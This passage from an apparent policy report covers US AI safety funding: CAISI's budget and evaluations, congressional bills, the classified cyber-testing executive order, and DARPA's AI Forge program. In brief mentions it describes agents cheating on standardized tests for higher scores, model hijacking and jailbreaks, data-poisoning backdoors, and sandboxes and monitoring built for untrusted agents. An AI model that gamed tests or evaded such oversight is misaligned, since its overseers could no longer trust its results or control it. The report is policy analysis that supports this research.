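CAISI used the system to compare American and Chinese models, and concluded that the Chinese ones were much more vulnerable to hijacking. It also published two evaluations of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, one of them titled *DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives*. The White House's AI Action Plan had asked for this kind of study.

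A government buying software has good reason to check whether a model is easy to hijack or repeats another state's propaganda. But a finding that Chinese models are worse also helps CAISI build international support for American AI, which is one of its five focus areas. The method behind the attack results can at least be applied to any developer's models, while political content is harder to judge even-handedly.

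Some alignment-related work did go on under these headings. For example, CAISI published research on agents that cheat on standardized tests to get a higher score. CAISI studied this as a problem with test results, but it is also an alignment problem, because a model that scores well without doing the task is not doing what its developers intended. This research is still evaluation, though, so it reveals the fault without providing a way to train it out.

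### What the assigned work would cost

Two outside groups have estimated how much funding CAISI would need. Both want a larger center, so their totals are best read as the cost of the work they chose to include.

IFP published its estimate after Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in cyber abilities. It collected the tasks that the Action Plan and Lutnick's statement had given CAISI and sorted them into four groups. It then estimated how many staff each group needed by talking to people at leading evaluation organizations and comparing CAISI with similar bodies, including Britain's institute.

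IFP estimated the cost of each employee by multiplying a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, a ratio it took from NIST's 2025 budget. That comes to about $350,000 a person. It then added roughly one support employee for every six to ten technical employees, 10% for overhead, 10% for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing.

With a budget of $26 million a year, a "limited" CAISI could run basic evaluations of American and foreign models and write baseline standards. With $84 million, an "equipped" one could do everything on the list. The most expensive group of tasks was developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million, followed by running the tests and monitoring the field, at $13.7 million.

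Using a single salary makes the calculation easy to follow, but IFP acknowledges that it overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The second error could matter, because the highest salary in NIST's plan for the 34 new positions was $169,279, well below IFP's midpoint, and NIST competes with AI companies for staff.

In mid-2025, the FAS memo proposed a more ambitious "CAISI+" at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. The memo, by a fellow in an AI safety policy program, called for 80 to 150 technical staff and compared the cost with that of Britain's institute and the government's supercomputing centers. At IFP's rate of $350,000 each, those employees would cost $28 million to $53 million a year. The rest would have to cover security operations, support staff and computing, among other things.

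Much of the setup cost comes from the decision to protect models from theft. Some tests require a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), which a foreign government might try to steal. So the memo calls for a computing facility that is cut off from outside networks and can resist attacks by other states. It cites an estimate that the facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

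FAS also proposed that CAISI conduct and fund research on alignment and control, which the 2027 request left out. Technical researchers, including those working on alignment, interpretability and evaluation, would make up 40% to 60% of the staff. FAS justified this in security terms, presenting reliable AI as a way to keep America's technological lead and avoid a disaster that could set the industry back, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power.

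The administration's $27 million request is almost the same as IFP's limited budget. IFP notes that NIST prepared the request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5. IFP estimates that CAISI could not afford to join the DARPA research on interpretability and control that the Action Plan recommended with that amount. The $84 million version would fund a small team.

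## What reasons did US lawmakers give for funding AI safety work?

In debates over CAISI, members of Congress have mostly justified money for AI testing as a way to keep the United States ahead, usually of China. Protection against cyberattacks and weapons is the next most common reason. A smaller group of lawmakers talks openly about people losing control of AI, but their bills would mainly regulate companies rather than fund research.

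Lawmakers gave most of these reasons on one day in June 2026, when the House science committee considered a bill to write CAISI into law.

### The June 2026 markup

At a markup on June 25, the committee met to amend ten AI bills and vote on whether to send them to the full chamber. One was the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Jay Obernolte had introduced a week earlier. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials. It would also authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the maximum Congress allowed the center for 2026.

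Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said the bill would help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and maintain American leadership in AI. He also cited the Chinese Communist Party's heavy investment in the technology. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, was less specific. In her office's statement, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), she presented the ten bills as a response to the "challenges and opportunities" of widespread AI use. Neither mentioned the possibility that a model might pursue goals its developers never intended.

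The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version of the bill the committee worked from, is mostly about security. The center would evaluate defenses against seven kinds of attack on AI systems, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Companies could volunteer their models for classified or unclassified tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The center would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries. The amendment gives alignment research only a small place, by requiring the center to help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards in areas such as robustness and interpretability.

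The bill would let the center's director publish evaluations but wouldn't require it, so the bill alone would not end CAISI's halt to publication. Information from a company could become public only with that company's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the company.

Members offered seven amendments to this text, according to the House Science Committee's record of the markup.

| Amendment | Sponsor | Result |
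|---|---|---|
| **Develop standards for AI agents** | Foster (D) | Adopted |
| **Include research on explainability and interpretability** | Foushee (D) | Adopted |
| **Assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously** | Whitesides (D) | Adopted |
| **Add child safety assessments** | Foushee (D) | Withdrawn |
| **Raise the authorization to $100 million** | Obernolte (R) | Withdrawn |
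| **Authorize appropriations and the reimbursement of loans** | Lofgren (D) | Withdrawn |
| **Let the center hire as many technical experts as it needs** | Obernolte (R) | Withdrawn |

The committee gave the center more work but no more money or staff. Two of the added tasks are close to alignment research: interpretability and the study of AI that does AI research on its own, which could advance faster than people can check it. The only amendment based on consumer protection, which concerned child safety, was among those withdrawn.

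Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities, Roll Call reported, but withdrew the $100 million amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The $100 million was close to the $84 million that IFP had estimated CAISI would need for everything the administration had assigned it. Babin, the chairman most concerned with American leadership, thought the center might need even more than the amendments proposed, but didn't want a number that would "undermine future progress on the bill". His support for more spending on testing is evidence against the theory that race rhetoric makes politicians hostile to safety work, but only weak evidence, because lawmakers risk little by supporting a larger budget before they have to vote on it.

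The committee approved the bill 29 to 0. The bill authorizes money for six fiscal years but expires five years after enactment.

The House has been slow to take up the bill. By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

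In early June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a more ambitious bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would authorize $300 million for CAISI over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That is the same annual rate as the withdrawn amendment. But the draft would also override many state AI laws. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates, labor groups and Democrats in Congress objected to that, while Republicans worried that regulation could hold back innovation. The larger sum for CAISI was thus tied to a dispute that had little to do with the reasons given for testing.

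### The 2024 bills

Lawmakers were making the leadership argument before the center got its current name. In September 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, the same committee approved a bill to authorize the institute within two days of the bill's introduction, according to Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). According to its official title, the bill was meant to keep the country ahead in studying and testing how robust, resilient and safe AI systems are. The title of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as introduced in the House, is almost identical but omits the words about robustness, resilience and safety.

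Republicans and Democrats had therefore already agreed to present the institute as a way to lead the world. MeriTalk reported that the proposal to write CAISI into law also builds on recommendations from a bipartisan House task force that Obernolte co-led in the previous Congress. In the later bill, lawmakers dropped the explicit reference to safety but kept the appeal to leadership.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists two other 2024 bills with similar aims, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. Neither became law, although the second bill's name framed AI as a race.

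Their last good chance came in December 2024, when House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer were working on a package of AI measures to attach to legislation that Congress had to pass. Axios (2024) reported that the deal fell through. But the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 created an Artificial Intelligence Security Center in the National Security Agency. The center's functions include guidance on defending AI systems against attack and on adopting AI securely in military and intelligence networks, but not research on what models might do without an attacker.

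In the same month, Congress passed a law for a center at the National Security Agency but did not pass one for the civilian institute. This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, but the wording of the two proposals may have had little to do with the outcome. An office at the National Security Agency fits naturally in a defense bill, whatever its sponsors say about it, while the civilian institute needed a broader deal between party leaders.

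### What outside groups told appropriators

Lawmakers also hear reasons from groups that want more spending. On April 21, 2026, a coalition of 26 advocacy groups, companies and universities wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee about NIST's budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, signed first, and other signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and the AI safety organization FAR.AI.

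The letter says NIST's work is essential to "maintain America's technological leadership", a mild form of the argument that the US is in a technology race, but it never mentions China or uses the phrase "national security". Its other main argument is scientific: regulators and companies can't manage AI's risks without good ways of measuring them, and NIST has more than a century of experience in measurement. The signatories added that better measurement would build public trust and protect people from harm.

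In their letter, the lawmakers asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI but didn't name a sum. They named interpretability as work that deserved full funding, which the administration's 2027 request for CAISI had not done. The House committee later proposed up to $15 million for CAISI. The letter may have helped, but the administration had already requested much more than $15 million, so the committee would have had to consider an increase anyway.

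An appeal to leadership can also win funding for export controls, as it did in the previous year's spending bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation had organized a similar letter, and its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the result as a sign that both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI". MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the bill raised the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, including those on AI chips, by 25%, to $235 million. The increase of about $47 million was nearly five times CAISI's entire ceiling for the year.

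The bill also provided $30 million for a national program that gives researchers access to computing power and data. The program could help university alignment researchers, who often can't afford to run large models, but it is open to all kinds of AI research.

### AI in the defense bills

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group that maintains the AGORA database of AI laws, found 37 sections on AI in the act for fiscal 2026. *The NDAA* (2026), by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, counts nearly two dozen provisions. The counts probably differ because the two sources define "AI-related" differently.

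The provision closest to alignment created the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior officials. Congress told the committee to write policy for evaluating and reducing the risks of AI systems far more advanced than today's, including any that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (bill quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). The committee must also study rival countries' AI capabilities. Its responsibilities end on December 31, 2027.

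Creating this committee seems to apply the threat frame, but supporters defended it with the race frame. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped shape the House and Senate versions, said that with the committee in place, the United States "will not fall behind in adopting the new technology". Advocates might believe both arguments, or they might have chosen the one that would appeal to lawmakers on a defense committee.

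Other sections of the act are about using AI and keeping out Chinese products:

- The Pentagon must remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, with exceptions for research and testing.
- A task force will coordinate "sandboxes", or separate computing environments in which military staff can experiment with AI.
- The Pentagon may establish institutes for basic AI research relevant to defense, but doesn't have to.
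- Congress gets more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them, according to Lawfare.

The institutes are the most likely of these to pay for alignment research. The law allows the Pentagon to give them money for research, shared computing and places to test AI, but it doesn't appropriate any. "Foundational" AI research also need not include alignment.

Congress was still working on the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 in early December 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A House Armed Services Committee text prepared for the bill has sections on a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models and on updating the policy for autonomous systems. The deployment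 section suggests that speed is a higher priority than it was in the section on artificial general intelligence, although such a framework could still require tests.

### Lawmakers who fear the technology itself

Some members of Congress have described advanced AI as a danger in its own right. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill, which has not become law, would create a testing program at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced models to take part. The dangers it covers include loss of human control, use as a weapon by an adversary, and harm to civil liberties and jobs.

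Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had led a series of hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, when Blumenthal chaired a Judiciary subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists six hearings in the series. Three were about regulation and legislation, one was about journalism, one was about election deepfakes, and in the last, industry insiders testified. Lawmakers thus often discussed consumer protection and the threat from AI together, and the bill that followed combines them too.

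In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Sanders compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The day before, President Trump had said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

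Framing AI as a threat can lead to research funding, as it has in Britain. But the members of Congress who use this framing most forcefully have asked for mandatory tests, approvals and bans. These measures could still increase demand for alignment research, since a company that has to prove its model is safe needs methods for doing so. However, the company, rather than the government, might pay for that research.

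Other members combine the two frames. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it pursues the AI race. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group, warned at the same event that the United States could lose its competitive edge if it fails to act on security concerns, according to Rep. Min's office. The chair of a House cybersecurity hearing also opened by raising both AI models that find flaws in software and the spread of Chinese models into American companies, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript.

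### Does security wording help a bill pass?

The table below sorts the main proposals by the reasons given in their texts and in their supporters' statements. "Scientific merit" means an appeal to the value of better measurement or research.

| Proposal | Reasons | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Advancement and Reliability Act (2024)** | Race; scientific merit | Cleared a House committee, then expired |
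| **NSA's AI Security Center (fiscal 2025 defense act)** | Threat, from attacks on AI | Enacted |
| **Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025)** | Threat; consumer protection | Not enacted |
| **AI Futures Steering Committee (fiscal 2026 defense act)** | Threat; race | Enacted |
| **Letter to House appropriators (2026)** | Race; scientific merit; some consumer protection | House committee proposed up to $15 million |
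| **AI Security and Innovation Act (2026)** | Race; threat, mostly from misuse | Cleared a House committee |
| **Sanders–Casar bill (2026)** | Threat | Not enacted |

Both enacted proposals were part of a defense act. The race frame and the threat frame each appear in proposals that passed and proposals that didn't, so neither distinguishes the two groups. Seven proposals are too few to support a general rule, and another reader could reasonably code some of them differently.

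The June markup provides a slightly better test because the committee and date were the same for every bill. Members unanimously approved both the CAISI bill and the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which deals with identifying AI-generated content. Bills on AI literacy and data centers' energy use each drew one vote against. Security wording can't have given the CAISI bill much of an advantage, since the other bills received nearly the same support.

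The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related laws and sections of laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Analysts had labeled each text by subject, the kind of risk it addressed and the method of government it used. About three-quarters of the texts (111) came from defense authorization acts, and military and public safety uses were the most common subject.

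The Emerging Technology Observatory found that security was also the most common risk label, ahead of reliability and safety. More than half of the texts labeled "security" dealt with cybersecurity. The "safety" label covered measures as different as keeping military vehicles running without GPS and reviewing protections against biological attacks, so it is a poor indicator of whether a text dealt with alignment.

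These results show that Congress usually legislates on AI through defense bills, but the sample contains no failed proposals, so it can't show whether security wording helps a proposal pass. If three-quarters of failed proposals were also about defense, the wording would make no difference.

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin did include failed bills in their research poster on why the United States has no AI safety law. They tracked 150 AI bills proposed between 2017 and August 2025. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and 89 stalled in committee. The other study's count of 147 enacted texts is higher because most of those were sections of larger laws, whereas they counted whole bills. AI proposals have been much more likely to pass as short sections of a defense act than as separate bills.

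Khan and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an outcome, to see what predicted that a bill would stall. They tested 12 factors, including eight topics, the sponsor's party and whether the bill had bipartisan support. No topic had a statistically significant effect. The only factor they reported as significant was the number of sponsors. Contrary to what one might expect, bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall.

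Even that finding is doubtful. The p-value for sponsors was 0.027, below the usual cutoff of 0.05. But a researcher who tests 12 factors is fairly likely to find one below 0.05 by chance, so the poster's stated method includes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests:

0.05 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.004

The published p-values appear to be uncorrected, and if so, the result for sponsors fails the test. The study also sorted bills by topic, not by the arguments in them, so a bill on government use of AI would get the same label whether its sponsor talked about China or saving money.

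A separate text study by Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan, discussed in a Niskanen Center interview, found that AI bills in Congress fall into several themes, including innovation, security, and data governance in health care. Democrats were more active on AI and more positive about promoting it. Security language is therefore common in AI bills but not universal. Researchers could in principle compare similar bills with and without it, but none of these studies did.

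Congress has paid for CAISI through spending bills without ever passing a law to establish it, so the answer would not determine what happens to funding either.

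## What changed when US model testing became partly classified?

In June 2026, President Trump put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of testing AI models' hacking abilities, and classified the testing process. CAISI, which already did this kind of testing, became at most an adviser. White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, although some have appeared since. No public document shows new money for the classified tests.

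### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI's role was still growing in the spring. On May 5 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for an administration that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions. It described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI.

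The agreements did little for openness. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI removed the details of the three new agreements from its website later in May without explanation. The 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about testing either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Security agencies were already involved in this work through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency task force formed in November 2024 and led by CAISI, a civilian office. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, CISA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among the first participants. They agreed to contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests together and run joint exercises in which they attack a model to find its weaknesses. By May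 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. The June order gave security agencies the lead in cyber testing and the civilian office a supporting role.

### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of standard tests for comparing models' cyber abilities, and to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

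Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

| Task | In charge | Consulted | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build the classified cyber tests** | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House officials; Commerce, through NIST | August 1 |
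| **Decide which models are covered** | NSA director | White House officials, CISA, the Pentagon | No separate date |
| **Design the voluntary access program** | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House officials; Commerce, through NIST | August 1 |
| **Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws** | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | July 2 |
| **Look for existing grant money for AI that detects software flaws** | White House budget office | National cyber director, CISA | July 2 |

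The order never mentions CAISI. Its parent, NIST, can advise on the tests, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about which models are covered. Even the advisory role was a late addition. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the order with a draft from May, notes that the White House added the commerce secretary to the consultation process only in the final version. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, while some industry officials wanted 14.

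The classified tests cover only cyber abilities. The order does not direct agencies to check whether a model deceives its users or pursues goals of its own. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in federal policy from AI safety (for example, aligning AI with human values) to protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

NSPM-11, a memorandum that Trump signed three days later, comes closer to addressing alignment. It requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement could create demand for alignment research without funding any.

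### Did the agencies get new money?

The order contains no dollar figure. Trump made it "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase that adds no money. The order's only step toward funding is a search for existing grant programs, which would pay people to build tools that find software flaws.

The Congressional Research Service found in July that the order relied on existing appropriations, which left it unclear how agencies would pay for their new duties. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

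CISA has been shrinking. The administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The agency had also lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. The White House's latest budget proposal would cut a further $700 million from CISA, 70 times the most Congress has given CAISI in a year. The cut might not fall on the new AI tests, since CISA does much else, but it makes extra staff for them less likely.

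The NSA has largely escaped deep cuts, and it is probably the best equipped of the three agencies to do the technical work. The public record shows no new funds for testing at any of the three, but the NSA's budget is secret, so it could have received classified money for testing.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing models internally. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials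 complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

By November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. That was too broad. NIST's own list of the center's releases has several items from after the reported halt:

- **July 17:** an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- **Summer:** a joint exercise with UK AISI.
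- **September 17:** an assessment of the cyber abilities of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, dated by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.
- **October:** practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI.
- **Open for comment until February 2027:** a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves a person's ability to do something.

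The security agencies also publish. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA jointly released guidance on responding to rogue AI agents, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

Both model assessments covered Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the first, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, and charted the best Chinese models against the best American ones. CAISI can test such models without an agreement with the developer, and publishing the results exposes no American company's secrets. The list has no clear equivalent for the American models that companies submit before release.

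The halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because CAISI's best-known assessments before June were also of Chinese models. Congress can still count evaluation reports, which NIST chose as the measure of success in its 2027 budget request. CAISI published at least three assessments of named models in fiscal 2026, all of Chinese models. But that count excludes work outsiders can't see, including most of what CAISI does under its agreements with American companies.

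### Senator Budd's letter

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt but not to the order's purpose. In a June 26 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he endorsed the effort to secure critical infrastructure and called the NSA's expertise critical. He also warned that other countries might steal American technology, feed models malicious instructions or poison their training data.

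Budd then argued for openness by citing competition with China. Budd wrote that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones, and that its findings on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Open results also gave other researchers something to build on. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible".

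Senator Budd used the race frame to defend publication, although its critics expect it to reduce the sharing of research. His argument works best for tests of Chinese models, because a finding that an American model is dangerous or easy to hijack would be harder to defend as a contribution to American leadership. The two assessments of Z.ai's models fit his argument, but there is no evidence that his letter led to them.

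Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share results with developers and researchers, but the wording is ambiguous. The order provides for sharing assessments "as appropriate", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase may refer only to the decision about which models are covered. If Budd is right, an intelligence official controls access to the results as well as the threshold.

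### New directors, a new name and the White House

CAISI went through these changes without stable leadership. In April the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and reportedly pushed Burns out after four days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over late that month and resigned in July, as Mitchell (2026) first reported in *SCOOP*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

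In July the White House also launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* notes that CAISI was not listed as a participant. According to Quartz, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would let the government decide which partners could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The June order had only invited companies to choose those partners with the government.

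The fall renaming, which replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", changed CAISI's duties much less. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists much the same duties as Lutnick's 2025 statement. According to the page, the center leads "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. The new arrangement could therefore divide the work, with the NSA and its partners running classified tests and CAISI running the rest.

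On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before.

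In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI. Their account fits the October report that senior CAISI officials were moving to the White House, under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had addressed the June letter to both men. If all these reports are accurate, some of CAISI's senior staff would answer to an official who helped stop their publications.

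### Expertise against independence

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it knows about attacks that it can't discuss publicly. It could use that knowledge to write more realistic tests than a civilian office could. Secrecy also helps because publishing the exact tasks could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. The Congressional Research Service adds that an early look at models could help agencies find vulnerabilities sooner. The extra money that some people expected from CAISI's closeness to the president hasn't arrived.

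There is a strong case for using the NSA's expertise, but that expertise is a weaker reason for taking the lead away from CAISI, which already had the NSA's help through TRAINS. The order added a classified process and put different officials in charge.

The Brennan Center doubts that those officials are ready. It argues that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI, and that a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could make coordination harder. It also says that David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly helped delay the order and dropped his objection once the review period shrank to 30 days.

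In a dispute that June, the Commerce Department's export control office directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because another company had warned that adversaries could get around the models' restrictions. The classified testing process didn't exist yet, but outsiders already faced the problem critics fear, because they had no published government evaluation to check the warning against. The Brennan Center wants Congress to create and fund an independent testing authority.

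Without published results, researchers lose a shared baseline. When CAISI publishes an evaluation and its methods, university laboratories and foreign institutes can repeat the tests and dispute the findings, but nobody outside the government can do that with a classified benchmark. Developers see their own results only when officials share them. CAISI's published methods preserve part of the baseline, but they are less useful when outside researchers can't compare their results with the government's.

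### What secrecy does to the funding count

If the NSA's secret budget included $10 million a year for the classified tests, as much as CAISI's entire appropriation, the two offices together would be spending $20 million a year. Published figures would show only half of that.

Published figures also can't show whether the classified work adds to total spending on testing. The NSA might have new money for it, or it might have moved staff from other cyber work. CAISI's appropriation would look the same in both cases. If CAISI's own tests moved to the NSA, CAISI's public budget could fall while total spending stayed level. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can see the classified accounts but can't publish them.

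The gap is probably smaller for alignment research than for AI security as a whole. The order limits the classified tests to cyber abilities, so most of the hidden money is likely to pay for security testing. The main exception is work under NSPM-11 on making military and intelligence systems "steerable, and controllable". Some of it could be real alignment research, and if agencies classify it, the researchers who could use its results won't see them or know what the work cost.

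## Did US defense money for alignment research add to civilian grants or replace them?

Defense money has probably neither added much to civilian grants nor replaced many of them so far. AI Forge, the main defense program for alignment research, opened to universities in June 2026, and its public site hadn't named any funded projects by late November. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university computer science, lost about 3% of its budget in fiscal 2026, after the White House had requested a cut of more than half. The White House has requested a similar cut for 2027, along with a very large increase for the Pentagon. If Congress agreed to both, military agencies would become the main public source of money for this research, even if nobody intended to replace civilian grants.

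### From one sentence to 15 challenges

AI Forge originated in a sentence of the July 2025 AI Action Plan that directed DARPA to work with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of problems, and on June 1 DARPA published 15 of them, five for each research area, in *AI Forge*, a guide for universities that want to apply.

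DARPA justifies the program by arguing that military AI has to act faster than people can supervise it, run on old equipment and pass strict certification. It says companies have little commercial reason to work on these problems, which therefore stay "underfunded and under-explored". *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides by the program's manager, likewise states that the market "will not solve this organically."

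CNAS made nearly the same argument in March 2026, when it asked DARPA and NSF to fund basic alignment research. The argument is more convincing for agents on classified networks than for general interpretability research, which companies also fund. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, for example, all contributed to Britain's Alignment Project. Still, AI Forge is the best American evidence for CNAS's view that security agencies will want alignment research for their own purposes. The program came out of the Action Plan, which focuses on winning the AI race, yet its guide discusses misaligned goals at length.

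### What the three areas cover

Interpretability research usually finds correlations, such as a feature inside the model that tends to be active when the model makes a certain decision. DARPA wants methods that show which internal mechanism caused the decision and predict what the mechanism will do under stress. One of the five challenges deals with failures that appear only after a long series of steps, when investigators can't look inside the model. Another is to automate explanations without producing fluent ones that misdescribe what the model did. The last is to find ways for people to check the scientific work of an AI system that knows more than they do, which alignment researchers call scalable oversight.

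DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for ways of preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned. DARPA's definition is close to the usual one for alignment research as a whole, so a search for the word "alignment" would badly undercount this program.

The guide describes two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. Its training objective may not capture what people wanted, or the model may learn something that works in training but fails in a new situation, like the agent that ran to the right instead of looking for the coin. DARPA wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for help when the stakes are high.

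A separate challenge is to build sandboxes on the assumption that the agent inside can't be trusted, because its learned goals may differ from its operator's. Approving every action in advance would make the agent too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and either monitoring the others as they happen or auditing a sample later.

Adversarial robustness is about withstanding attackers, who could, for example, slip a few manipulated files into a training set and create a backdoor that activates only in particular circumstances. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, so it asks for training methods that limit the damage. Other challenges in this area include defending against AI systems that launch thousands of probing attacks per second, and keeping a group of agents working when an enemy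 has taken over some of them.

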